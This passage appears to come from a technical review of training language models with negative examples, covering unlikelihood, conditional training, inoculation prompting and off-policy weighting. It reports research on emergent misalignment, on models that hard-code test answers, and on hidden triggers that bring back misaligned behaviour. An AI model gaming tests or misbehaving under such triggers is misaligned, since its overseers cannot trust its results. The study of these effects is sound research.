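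Unlikelihood may have done poorly partly because it was applied to every token of an offensive sentence, which penalises articles and commas too. This is the same problem described earlier for wrong solutions in mathematics. Penalising only the offensive words might have done less damage.

It is also unclear how much the bad examples contributed. Filtering kept or removed whole documents, while conditional training labelled individual sentences, so conditional training had finer labels as well as more text. Korbak and colleagues say that labelling segments worked substantially better than labelling documents, which suggests that the finer labels helped.

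Labels worked better when they were present from the start of training. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when labelling began halfway through training, and 0.0023 when it covered only about the last tenth. This counts against trying to repair a finished model with a small labelled file.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses the labels differently. It inserts a marker for unsafe content at random positions in harmful passages, where it takes up 5% of the length, and never inserts it in safe text. During generation, a modified beam search discourages continuations that are likely to lead to the marker. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses the same marker and search. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model learns to estimate the probability that a text is bad, and the search uses this estimate to reject candidates.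 The bad examples are necessary because a model can't learn to predict a marker it has never seen. However, this method lowers the probability of bad text partly during generation, rather than entirely through the training loss.

### Labels on the model's own samples

A fixed corpus may contain few of the mistakes that a particular model makes. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) therefore labels samples from the model being trained. It sorts the samples by reward into equal-sized groups, gives each group its own token, and trains the model on all groups using cross-entropy with a KL penalty. It then draws new samples conditioned on the best group's token and repeats the process.

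GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 52% of prompts chosen to provoke offensive text. Training with Quark reduced this to 3.5%, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reduced it to 4.4%.

Lu and colleagues also tried training on only the best of the five groups. Toxicity fell further, from 3.5% to 1.4% on the validation prompts, but the text became much less fluent (perplexity under a larger model rose from 12.7 to 21.9) and much less varied (the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.79 to 0.43). They suspect the model overfitted to a small set of samples. The worse examples seem to have done more to preserve the model's range than to teach it what to avoid. A further run on the best group without the token gave 14.6% toxicity. This is hard to explain, because every example in that group had the same token, so the token carried no information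 about quality.

Repetition, the original use of unlikelihood, gives a more direct comparison. The table shows GPT-2's results on Wikipedia text.

| Training | Repeated two-word sequences | Perplexity | Human rating of overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.2% | 24.2 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 39.9% | 26.2 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.1% | 28.6 | 3.00 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 18.8% | 28.0 | 3.87 |

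Unlikelihood reduced repetition more than the labels did. Lu and colleagues find this unsurprising, since unlikelihood penalises repetition directly. A label on a whole passage records only that the passage is very repetitive, whereas unlikelihood identifies the tokens responsible. Adding the unlikelihood loss cut repetition by half and raised the human rating by more than a point, which suggests that the labels had not supplied everything the loss does.

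### Asking for the bad output during training

Inoculation prompting, which two groups published in October 2025, requires only a description of the unwanted behaviour, whereas conditional training requires each example to be judged. The developer edits the training prompts to include an instruction asking for the behaviour, trains on the unchanged responses, and leaves the instruction out when using the model.

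In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The models learned to write in both Spanish and capitals. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, the trained GPT-4.1 answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. The training responses were the same as before, and none were in English.

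Their more serious test concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. A model that learns to write insecure code, for example, may also express hostility to humans. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts removed most of this effect on three datasets. An instruction that described the insecure code also worked, but a similar one that did not mention the flaw was ineffective.

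*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could still learn something useful from such data. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answers to a visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to pass only that test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions without it. With two of the four instructions, the model gave more correct solutions than it had before training. Presumably the cheating solutions still taught it Python syntax and how to follow a request. The method also worked against flattery, offensive replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, though small changes of wording could ruin it. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning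 with "Respond".

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad response less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Cross-entropy supports this, since it pushes up an output's logit in proportion to 1 - p, where p is the probability the model already gives that output. Suppose a model shows the behaviour 5% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it, and training continues until it reaches 95% on the training prompts. The logit has to rise by 5.9 if those prompts lack the instruction, but by only 0.75 if they include it. Even if the whole 0.75 carried over to ordinary prompts, the model would show the behaviour on only 10% of them.

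On this account, instructions that draw out more of the behaviour before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. The fifth case is a problem for the account, because none of the instructions made the Qwen2 model cheat before training, yet they still protected it. The instructions may have made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear in samples. The experiment doesn't show that.

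In another test, which fits the explanation better, Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob". That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A counterpart for capital letters, "You are Alice", worked less well.

If this explanation is right, inoculation limits how much of the bad behaviour spreads from the data but does little to remove bad behaviour the model already has, so it isn't a substitute for a negative loss. It also doesn't closely resemble conditional training, because the file need not contain good examples for contrast. The instruction relies on a meaning the model learned earlier.

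### When the label becomes a trigger

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, provide the main evidence against relying on labels of this kind. They confirm that inoculated models pass the usual tests for emergent misalignment, but show that the bad behaviour returns when a prompt resembles the training prompts. Some of this is expected, since a model trained to misbehave on request should do so, but it is worrying which prompts count as similar.

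In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler would have answered them, along with 3,000 harmless examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked for the model's name, using a format that had appeared in the 90 questions. Models trained without the instruction said Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction, called inoculation, nearly eliminated this in nine of ten runs when the test had no system prompt. When the test included the training instruction, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction.

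The models trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The harmless instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

The small model with u and v shows how this can happen. Training under one instruction changes the outputs under another according to the dot product of their gradients. Two instructions that share most of their words may have similar gradients, even if one contains "never". To make the model behave differently under the two instructions, the file would probably need examples of good behaviour under the opposite instruction. Conditional training has such examples, because good text follows the good token throughout the corpus.

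The trigger can also be an unintended label. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When the code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The form of the code examples had apparently served as a label. Adding good examples without a negative term therefore limited the bad behaviour to fewer prompts but did not remove it.

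Training on samples from the model itself reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When the instruction was present, 22% of its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself under that instruction. Training on its own answers also eliminated the misalignment under instructions that were only similar or opposite. In two other models, conditional misalignment was higher when the training data were less probable. This is consistent with the idea that surprise causes the unwanted change, although training on its own samples did not help one of the two, Qwen3-32B, in the direct comparison.

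These results vary a lot with the wording. A different instruction for the Hitler data suppressed the persona in every run, and only close copies of the instruction brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues still consider the methods potentially useful, because they often lower the rate of bad behaviour even when a trigger is present. But a developer who tests only ordinary prompts could easily conclude that labelled data had removed a behaviour when training had only made it depend on a trigger.

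### How models handle a "not"

A label in plain language works only if the model responds to its meaning. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of the cases where they had answered the ordinary one correctly. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

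Yoon and colleagues traced the cause inside several open models. The word "not" weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that promote a default answer of the same kind, such as "Paris". This process doesn't reliably identify which answer to exclude. If the signal for "Madrid" is strong, the suppression is too weak, and if the default answer is the same as the original one, the model often repeats it. In Gemma 3-12B, one component normally directed about 37% of its attention to the words that identify the answer. Under negation, this fell to 8.6% when the model succeeded but only to 17.2% when it failed.

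They then trained Gemma 3-12B to do better, which gave another comparison between positive examples and negative losses. The table gives percentages for questions of the same type as the training data. "Right kind" is the share of changed answers that still belong to the right category, such as cities. Diversity is low when one answer dominates its category.

| Training | Changed the answer | Right kind | Diversity |
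|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 100 | 91 |
| Positive examples | 97 | 100 | 8 |
| Unlikelihood | 100 | 54 | 75 |
| DPO | 100 | 43 | 74 |
| ALiT | 97 | 100 | 87 |

The model learned from positive examples to give a few stock answers, which usually differed from the original. When the original was the model's most common substitute, the share of changed answers fell from 34% to 19% after this training. Unlikelihood and DPO reliably removed the original answer but often replaced it with something of the wrong kind.

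ALiT, the method Yoon and colleagues propose, trains the model toward target probabilities instead of using a loss term that simply pushes an answer down. To compute the targets, it measures how the word "not" changes the model's logits and enlarges that change until another token scores higher than the original answer by a margin. The margin is larger when the model is more confident in the original answer. Training on these targets worked better than a negative loss, but the method first had to compute probabilities in which the unwanted answer was already less likely.

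### The position of the label

Conditional training and failures of negation are easier to reconcile if we ask where the label appears during training and whether it is still there afterwards. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop claiming that a mayor resigned. One training document reads "The next sentence is false. The mayor resigned." and another reads "The mayor did not resign."

In the first document, cross-entropy raises the probability of "resigned" after "The mayor". The warning is part of the context, so this update may or may not carry over to contexts without it. In the second document, the update raises the probability of "did" after "The mayor", which lowers the probability of "resigned" at the point where the true and false sentences first differ. The model also learns to predict the negation. The second document is therefore an ordinary positive example of a true sentence,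 and it can work without a label at generation.

A bad example can be kept as labelled data only when there is a true sentence to write about it. Training on "17 × 24 is not 418" teaches a model to write that sentence but does little to help it produce 408.

The special tokens of Korbak and colleagues worked even though they stand outside the sentence, like the warning in the first document. But their models always generated text after the good token, which billions of tokens of training data had contrasted with the bad one. An inoculated model normally runs without its instruction, and it may never have seen good behaviour under a similar instruction with the opposite meaning. The failures that Dubiński and colleagues report occur in such cases, where no training example distinguished the good cases from the bad. This plausibly explains the different results, but none of these studies tested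 it directly, and they also differ in model size, amount of data and kind of bad behaviour.

A decisive experiment would train four copies of one current model from the same checkpoint, using the same good text and the same judgements about which outputs are bad. The first copy would train on the good text and apply unlikelihood to the bad outputs, the second would train on the good text alone, the third on all the text marked with good and bad tokens, and the fourth on all the text with warnings in plain language. The judgements would have to cover equally small pieces of text for every copy, so that finer labels could not explain a difference. Each copy would then be tested on the same questions after the good label, with no label, and after labels that resemble the bad one but mean the opposite. Labelled data would count as a replacement for the negative loss if the third copy produced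 as little bad output as the first in all three conditions. If it did so only after the good label, it could replace the loss only where the developer controls every prompt. If the second copy did equally well after the good label, the bad examples would have contributed nothing there.

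## Whether negative weights on a fixed dataset can be made positive

A developer can try to subtract bad examples instead of labelling them. If a file contains 30 copies of an unwanted output, a negative weight equal to 10 copies leaves an ordinary file with 20. This doesn't work when the negative weight exceeds 30 copies, because a file can't contain fewer than zero copies.

### The net weight of an output

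Take a single context and add up all the weights, positive and negative, that the training loss places on output j. Call this sum the net weight, w_j. The loss is then

-Σ w_j log p_j

If every output's net weight w_k is zero or more, the loss is the cross-entropy on a dataset that contains each output in proportion to its net weight, so the two give equal gradients at every step. If some w_k is negative, the loss falls without limit as that output's probability p_k approaches zero, but the loss on ordinary examples is never below zero. A signed dataset is therefore equivalent to an ordinary one exactly when no output has a negative net weight.

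In the earlier example, the data contained A, B, C and D with shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and B was the unwanted output. The table shows the effect of adding a negative weight to B.

| Weight added to B | Net weight of B | Total of all net weights | Final probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| -0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| -0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| -0.4 | -0.1 | 0.6 | no minimum |

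A weight of -0.1 has the same effect as deleting a third of the Bs, and -0.3 has the same effect as deleting them all. At -0.4 there are no Bs left to delete, and the loss keeps falling as the model makes B less likely.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* for a family of models that includes softmax. Training has a stable end point if the positive weights outweigh the negative ones in total and the signed average of the data is something the model could produce. When every output has its own logit, these conditions require every net weight to be positive.

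The condition can be looser for other models. Suppose a model predicts a number and its loss is half the squared error. A good example with target 1 and weight 1, together with a bad example with target 0 and weight -0.5, gives the same gradients as one good example with target 2 and weight 0.5. An ordinary example can therefore replace the pair, even though the bad example has a negative net weight. This works because numbers, unlike tokens, lie on a line, so the target can move further from the bad example, from 1 to 2.

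Shared parameters also loosen the condition. If a network can't distinguish two contexts, their net weights add, so net weights of -0.1 in one context and 0.3 in the other become 0.2 for both. This might explain why small negative weights often do no harm, although a large network can distinguish most contexts.

However, the condition nearly always fails for answers sampled from a model. Suppose a file contains "The capital of Australia is Canberra" with weight 2 and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with weight -1. The words the answers share have a net weight of 1, so they act as an ordinary example. But after "is", "Canberra" has a net weight of 2 and "Sydney" has a net weight of -1, so the loss has no minimum. If a checker always gives the same verdict on the same text, it never both accepts and rejects the same complete answer. Every rejected answer therefore differs from all the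 accepted ones after some point, and its net weight is negative from there on.

### Negative weights that come from small samples

Sometimes net weights are negative only in the sample, and the true net weights are all positive. Suppose a fifth of a large collection of messages is spam, and someone also has a separate sample of spam. Subtracting a fifth of the spam distribution from the collection's distribution leaves the ordinary messages. No true net weight can be negative, because the collection contains every kind of spam at least as often as the subtraction removes it.

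Finite samples don't have this guarantee. If a particular spam message makes up one in 10,000 messages in the collection, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. If that sample misses the message but the spam sample contains it, the subtraction gives it a negative net weight. Long texts seldom occur twice, so nearly all the long texts in the spam sample would get negative weights.

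Researchers on classification ran into the same problem in positive-unlabelled learning, where a classifier learns from known members of one class and a collection of unsorted examples. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2015), in *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, used a subtraction of this kind to estimate a classifier's loss. In the spam example,

0.8 × (loss on ordinary messages) = (loss on all messages) - 0.2 × (loss on spam)

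where each loss is the average of -log p, and p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label "ordinary". The right-hand side needs no message that anyone has confirmed to be ordinary. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many samples. But its last term puts a negative weight on calling each known spam message ordinary.

A flexible network can memorise the spam sample and make that term as large as it likes. The estimated loss on ordinary messages then drops below zero, which is impossible for the true loss. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a sign of overfitting and replaces the estimate with zero whenever it is negative. In practice, when the estimate is too low in a batch, the algorithm takes a step that raises it.

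This correction limits the damage from negative weights without removing them. It would also protect a language model less well than a classifier. Good text usually has several acceptable continuations, so even a perfect language model's loss on it is well above zero. The estimate could therefore be much too low while still above zero.

A label that only rules something out raises the same difficulty. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, trained classifiers on labels that name a class the example does not belong to, and a 2019 follow-up extended the method to any loss. The method assumes that each wrong class is equally likely to be the one named. With four possible answers, the label "not 418" then becomes a weight of -2 on 418 and 1 on each of the other three.

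These weights average to a single positive example of the right answer. The table shows the net weights after three such labels for 17 × 24, where the right answer is 408.

| Labels drawn | 398 | 418 | 428 | 408 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not 398, not 418, not 428 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| not 398, not 398, not 418 | -3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Three labels that cover all the wrong answers are equivalent to exactly three positive examples of 408, but three random labels have only a 22% chance of covering them all. Otherwise, at least one answer has a negative net weight, and the loss has no minimum. The assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely also doesn't fit a language model's own mistakes well, since the model in this example writes 398 more than three times as often as 428.

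### Spreading a negative weight over its neighbours

Physicists' more accurate simulations of particle collisions subtract contributions that would otherwise count twice, which leaves some simulated events with negative weights. *A Positive Resampler for Monte Carlo Events with Negative Weights* (Andersen, Gütschow and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that makes all the weights positive while keeping the totals that a physicist would measure. Suppose a group of similar events contains six with weight 1 and two with weight -1. The total is 4, so giving each of the eight events a weight of 0.5 leaves it unchanged.

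For this to work, each group must have a positive total, and the differences between events within a group must not matter for later measurements. Physicists can satisfy both requirements. The total estimates how often a real kind of collision happens, so it is positive if the sample is large enough, and a detector cannot distinguish very similar collisions. But the method doesn't recover the precision lost when weights cancel. If a quarter of the events have a weight of -1 and the rest a weight of 1, estimating the total to the same relative precision takes four times as many events as it would if every weight were 1.

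Groups are hard to choose for language data. "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 418" are similar by most measures of text, but a group that contains both would give the wrong answer a positive weight. Grouping by the final answer would separate them, but the group for 418 would then contain only negative weights, so its total would be negative. Resampling suits cases like the spam collection, where a negative weight is an accident of sampling. But when a weight is negative because a checker judged the answer wrong, grouping that answer with correct ones would erase the distinction the checker made.

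### Rewards on stored answers

Off-policy reinforcement learning also trains on a signed dataset, because the stored answers stay the same while the model changes. Let μ be the distribution that produced the answers, and let c be a baseline subtracted from every reward. Le Roux and colleagues show that REINFORCE then minimises a loss with four parts:

constant + R⁺ · KL(μ⁺ ‖ p) - R⁻ · KL(μ⁻ ‖ p) - c · KL(μ ‖ p)

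Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the distributions of answers with positive and negative rewards, weighted by reward size, and R⁺ and R⁻ are the average sizes of those rewards over the whole dataset. The R⁺ term pulls the model toward the good answers, and the R⁻ term, which has no lower limit, pushes it away from the bad ones. If c is negative, the last term pulls the model toward everything in the dataset, including the bad answers.

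With rewards of 1 and -1, a baseline of -1 changes the weights to 2 and 0. The pull toward the whole dataset then cancels the push away from the wrong answers, so the model only imitates the right ones. A baseline of -1.5 gives weights of 2.5 and 0.5, and the model imitates the wrong answers too. A low enough baseline can therefore always remove the negative weights, but it erases or reverses the effect of the negative examples. The same shift is harmless for fresh samples, as described earlier, because μ and p are equal and the last term has no gradient.

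TOPR, the method in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, keeps the negative weights but shrinks them as the wrong answers become less likely. It multiplies the weight of each wrong answer by p/μ, the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and caps this ratio at 1. An answer that has become ten times less likely therefore has a tenth of its original weight. Right answers keep their full weight. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective is bounded, and that it would be unbounded if the negative weights had a minimum size above zero.

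The experiments tested TOPR on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters generated 16 answers to each GSM8K training question and 32 to each MATH question, and was then trained on them once, without a KL penalty. On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its answers lacked the required final line. PPO made little progress because it stops updating on an answer once the answer's probability has changed by more than a set amount. DPO did better than both but remained well below TOPR.

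Training on the correct answers alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. But about a third of the stored answers were wrong, so that run also had about a third less data. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the base model's first-attempt accuracy.

Another experiment is better evidence that the wrong answers helped. Le Roux and colleagues ran several rounds of sampling and training, each with 50,000 examples. They compared selecting answers at random with a rule that kept only one right answer per question and filled the remaining places with wrong ones. The rule raised accuracy on GSM8K from 75.4% to 79.6%. It was less effective in the early rounds on MATH, where right answers were scarce.

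### How low the baseline should be

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) change only the baseline of the simple update, setting it somewhat below the average reward. Good answers then count for more and bad ones for less. They prove that training with this baseline improves on the policy that produced the data, and conclude that off-policy training should rely more on good answers than on bad ones.

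A small example in Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, helps explain why the average itself is a bad choice. Three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the stored data contain them with shares of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58. An action's net weight is its share multiplied by the difference between its reward and the baseline. If every action has its own logit, one update moves the logit of action j in proportion to

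w_j - p_j · W

where W is the total of the net weights. With the average as the baseline, W is exactly zero. The model's own probabilities then have no influence on the update, and each logit moves by the same amount every time. The action with the largest net weight eventually takes all the probability, and this is the action with reward 0.8, because it is common in the data. The same formula gives the results for other baselines.

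| Baseline | Net weights | Final probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | -0.17, 0.13, 0.04 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | -0.09, 0.30, 0.07 | 0, 0.91, 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0, 0.48, 0.10 | 0, 0.83, 0.17 | 0.83 |
| -1 | 0.30, 1.08, 0.20 | 0.19, 0.68, 0.13 | 0.67 |

With a baseline of 0.3, the loss has no minimum, but the probabilities still settle because the logit of the worst action keeps falling while the other two rise together. A negative net weight therefore need not make training collapse, as long as W is positive. At a baseline of 0, the dataset is an ordinary one with the worst action deleted, and at -1 the model imitates that action as well. None of these baselines leads to the best policy, which is to always choose the third action, because that action is so rare in the data. A baseline of 0.9 can lead to it, but W is then negative and the outcome depends on where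 training starts. Training converges on the third action if it starts from equal probabilities, but on the second if it starts from the shares in the data.

The balance W = 0 is common in current methods. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the total weight that about two dozen rules give to right and wrong answers. GRPO and many of its variants give equal totals to both. In the paper's experiments on programming problems, the models trained on newly sampled answers with clipping, so the fixed-data analysis applies only loosely. Giving more weight to the wrong answers made the models learn quickly at first, but reward later declined and the answers became less varied. The change in the network's parameters also stayed close to a single direction, mostly in the output layer.

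Le Roux and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Arnal and colleagues. They varied the baseline in TOPR and found that accuracy was highest when right answers made up only 10–20% of the total weight, whatever their share of the data. For a dataset that is half right, a share of 15% requires a baseline of 0.7, which gives weights of 0.3 to right answers and -1.7 to wrong ones. The results probably differ because TOPR's negative weights fade as the wrong answers become unlikely, whereas those of Arnal and colleagues do not. Negative weights that fade can be much larger at the start of training.

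Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, view imitating bad answers more favourably. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the ordinary imitation loss on every stored answer, as Yao and colleagues also show. Cao and colleagues prove that this makes the model pessimistic in the sense used in offline reinforcement learning, meaning that it behaves as though outputs the data hardly cover were worse than they seem. A model trained on stored answers can easily overestimate such outputs, because nothing in the data corrects it.

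Their guarantee requires the data to cover what every candidate model might write, unless the shift is added, in which case the trained model does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The required shift, δ, shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts and is about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight answers each. At this size the imitation term leaves nearly all of the negative weight in place, so it doesn't turn the dataset into one with only positive weights. The proof also assumes a search that finds the exact minimum and a KL penalty, which Arnal and colleagues discuss only as an extension.

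### Weights that fade as the output becomes unlikely

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *RIFT* that a fixed negative weight makes the gradient explode, but they measure the gradient with respect to p. The gradient with respect to the logits never exceeds one, as calculated earlier. Huo and colleagues also point this out, and they attribute the problem to repetition. Each time training reuses a bad answer, it pushes against that answer about as hard as before, even if the model has almost stopped producing it. The answer's probability falls exponentially with the number of steps, and further updates keep changing shared parameters without any added benefit.

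Negative preference optimization, or NPO, was designed for unlearning and makes the push fade. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, start from the DPO loss and leave out the preferred response. Apart from a constant factor, this leaves

(2/β) · log[1 + (p / p_ref)^β]

with p_ref as in DPO. The loss is never below zero. Its gradient is that of a negative weight on the output, of size

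2 p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

This weight is 1 at the start of training, when p equals p_ref, and approaches zero as p falls. β determines how quickly the weight shrinks, and as β approaches zero the method becomes ordinary gradient ascent. The table compares the sizes of the negative weights.

| Current probability / starting probability | Fixed weight | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
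| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The ratio is for the whole response, so small changes in token probabilities compound quickly. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the response's probability falls to 13% of its starting value. TOPR's weight is then 0.13, and NPO's is 0.24 at β = 1 but still 0.90 at β = 0.1. With a small β, NPO can therefore make a long response much less likely before the weight falls substantially.

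Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On a benchmark for forgetting facts about invented authors, they report reasonable results when the model must forget half of the data, whereas earlier methods already did poorly with a tenth. NPO can still collapse, because the weight never quite reaches zero.

Clipping in GRPO is a more abrupt version of the same fix. In the usual setting, a wrong answer's token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has fallen by 20%. Yao and colleagues tested whether clipping or the reweighting by probability ratios keeps GRPO stable on old samples. On GSM8K, with a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, removing the ratios made almost no difference, while REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Much looser clipping sped up learning, and training remained stable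 except on a fixed dataset of answers stored before training, where learning was faster but less stable.

*RIFT* uses ordinary cross-entropy on right answers and penalizes each wrong answer by its probability p, so the push against a wrong answer shrinks in proportion to p. Unlike NPO and TOPR, it doesn't divide by the starting probability. For the earlier 200-token response with a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁰, the formula would give practically no push. The penalty can affect long answers only if the program applies it to smaller units, such as single tokens.

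Liu and colleagues compare the method with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using eight stored answers to each of 3,000 MATH problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method averaged 37.0% accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, and rejection sampling averaged 25.6%. The averages were 48.7% and 45.8% with the 7-billion-parameter version, and 44.3% and 42.4% with Qwen3-1.7B. But rejection sampling used a learning rate five times higher, and the two methods ran in different software, so the gains, especially the largest one, can't be attributed to the wrong answers alone.

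### Whether distant negatives cause the damage

Huo and colleagues then tested whether the harm comes from bad outputs that the model has already moved away from. In a simulated task with a continuous action, they removed different parts of the negative data and kept everything else the same. Removing the bad actions close to the model's current behaviour hardly changed how often training collapsed. Removing the distant ones prevented collapse, and so did limiting the size of the updates they caused.

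This is strong evidence for that task, but it only partly applies to language models. The policy was a Gaussian, a bell curve around a preferred action, and its gradient grows without limit as a bad action gets further from the preferred one. With softmax, which language models use, the gradient levels off, so distant negatives still affect the model but their effect stops growing.

In the same environment, increasing the negative weight from zero first raised the reward above what good examples alone had achieved, then lowered it. The researchers had placed the best action beyond the good examples, on the side away from nearby bad ones. The result therefore shows that negative weights can help a model extrapolate, but not how often they do.

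Their own method leaves the weight of a bad output unchanged until its probability falls below a threshold, and then reduces the weight in proportion to a power of that probability. TOPR is a special case, with the starting probability as the threshold and a power of one. Under this rule, a softmax probability falls as a power of the number of steps instead of exponentially.

They also trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. All the methods used the same fixed set of correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives percentages on new puzzles.

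| Training | Solved on the most likely answer | Solved within 8 attempts | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | 6.8 | 14.4 | 99.5 |
| A variant of TOPR | 7.5 | 14.4 | 99.1 |
| DPO | 2.3 | 8.5 | 66.2 |
| Fading beyond a threshold | 7.6 | 15.7 | 99.4 |

In a related comparison with two runs per setting, models trained on correct solutions alone solved 14.0% of the puzzles within eight attempts, and models trained with all negative weights reduced by a constant factor solved 14.2%. The differences are small, and Huo and colleagues chose the settings by their results on validation puzzles. The experiment shows that DPO can do badly when it reuses the same pairs for a long time, even though its loss is bounded. For the other methods, it gives little reason to prefer one way of fading to another.

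### Which repairs a file of examples can reproduce

A developer who can only supply a training file can delete some or all copies of an unwanted output, or compute weights from a low baseline and repeat each example in proportion to its weight. Resampling also produces an ordinary file where suitable groups exist. In each case the weights are fixed before training and none is negative, so training on the file reproduces every update.

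NPO, TOPR and the other fading methods use weights that depend on the current model, so no fixed file reproduces their updates, but a file can sometimes reproduce their end point. In the example with four outputs, we can add an NPO term on B with β = 1, a starting weight of 0.4 and a starting probability of 0.3. The loss had no minimum with a fixed weight of this size, but the NPO weight shrinks as B becomes less likely, and training settles when B has a probability of 0.11. The NPO weight is then about 0.21, which leaves B with a net weight of 0.09. The matching file keeps about 9 of every 30 Bs and all the other examples. A little algebra gives the number of Bs to keep for one context, but for a network with shared parameters, one would have to train with NPO to find it.

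Most wrong answers never appear among the good examples, so a model that could fit every question separately would end up the same with or without the penalty, as with token-level unlikelihood. The large difference that TOPR's negative weights made on GSM8K must therefore come from shared parameters and from stopping training well before convergence.

A KL penalty gives a more useful end point. Cao and colleagues analyse a version of the group-relative update that adds -β log(p/p_ref) to each answer's reward before subtracting the average. As a wrong answer becomes less likely, this term grows, so the answer's negative weight rises towards zero and eventually becomes positive. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, the update stops making the wrong answer less likely once its probability relative to a right one is about 7.4 times lower than under the reference model. They show that the update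 minimises the variance of the adjusted rewards, which can't fall below zero. If the stored answers cover everything the reference model might write, the minimum is reached at the distribution p* described earlier, so a developer can prepare the matching positive examples without first training on negative weights.

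## Where the probability taken from a bad output goes

A negative term lowers the probability of a bad output without specifying what the model should produce instead, as a positive example does. The softmax and the shared parameters then determine which other outputs gain that probability.

In the earlier example of 17 × 24, only 408 is right and a developer penalises 418. For simplicity, each answer is a single token with its own logit. The table compares the unlikelihood step calculated earlier, of size 1 on the logits, with the result of many small steps that bring 418 down to 1%. The last column shows the end point of ordinary training on a fixed file of replacements drawn from the starting model with 418 left out.

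| Answer | Start | One step | 418 at 1% | Fixed file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 0.50 | 0.588 | 0.914 | 0.714 |
| 418 | 0.30 | 0.211 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 428 | 0.15 | 0.152 | 0.060 | 0.214 |
| 408 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.016 | 0.071 |

The right answer becomes less likely, although nothing penalised it and the step raises its logit by 0.021. The sum in the softmax denominator grows by about 5%, so an answer gains probability only if its logit rises by more than 0.051, as the logits of 398 and 428 do.

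For small steps there is an exact rule. When training penalises token k, another token j gains probability if

p_j > Σ p_i² - p_k (1 - p_k), with the sum over every i except k.

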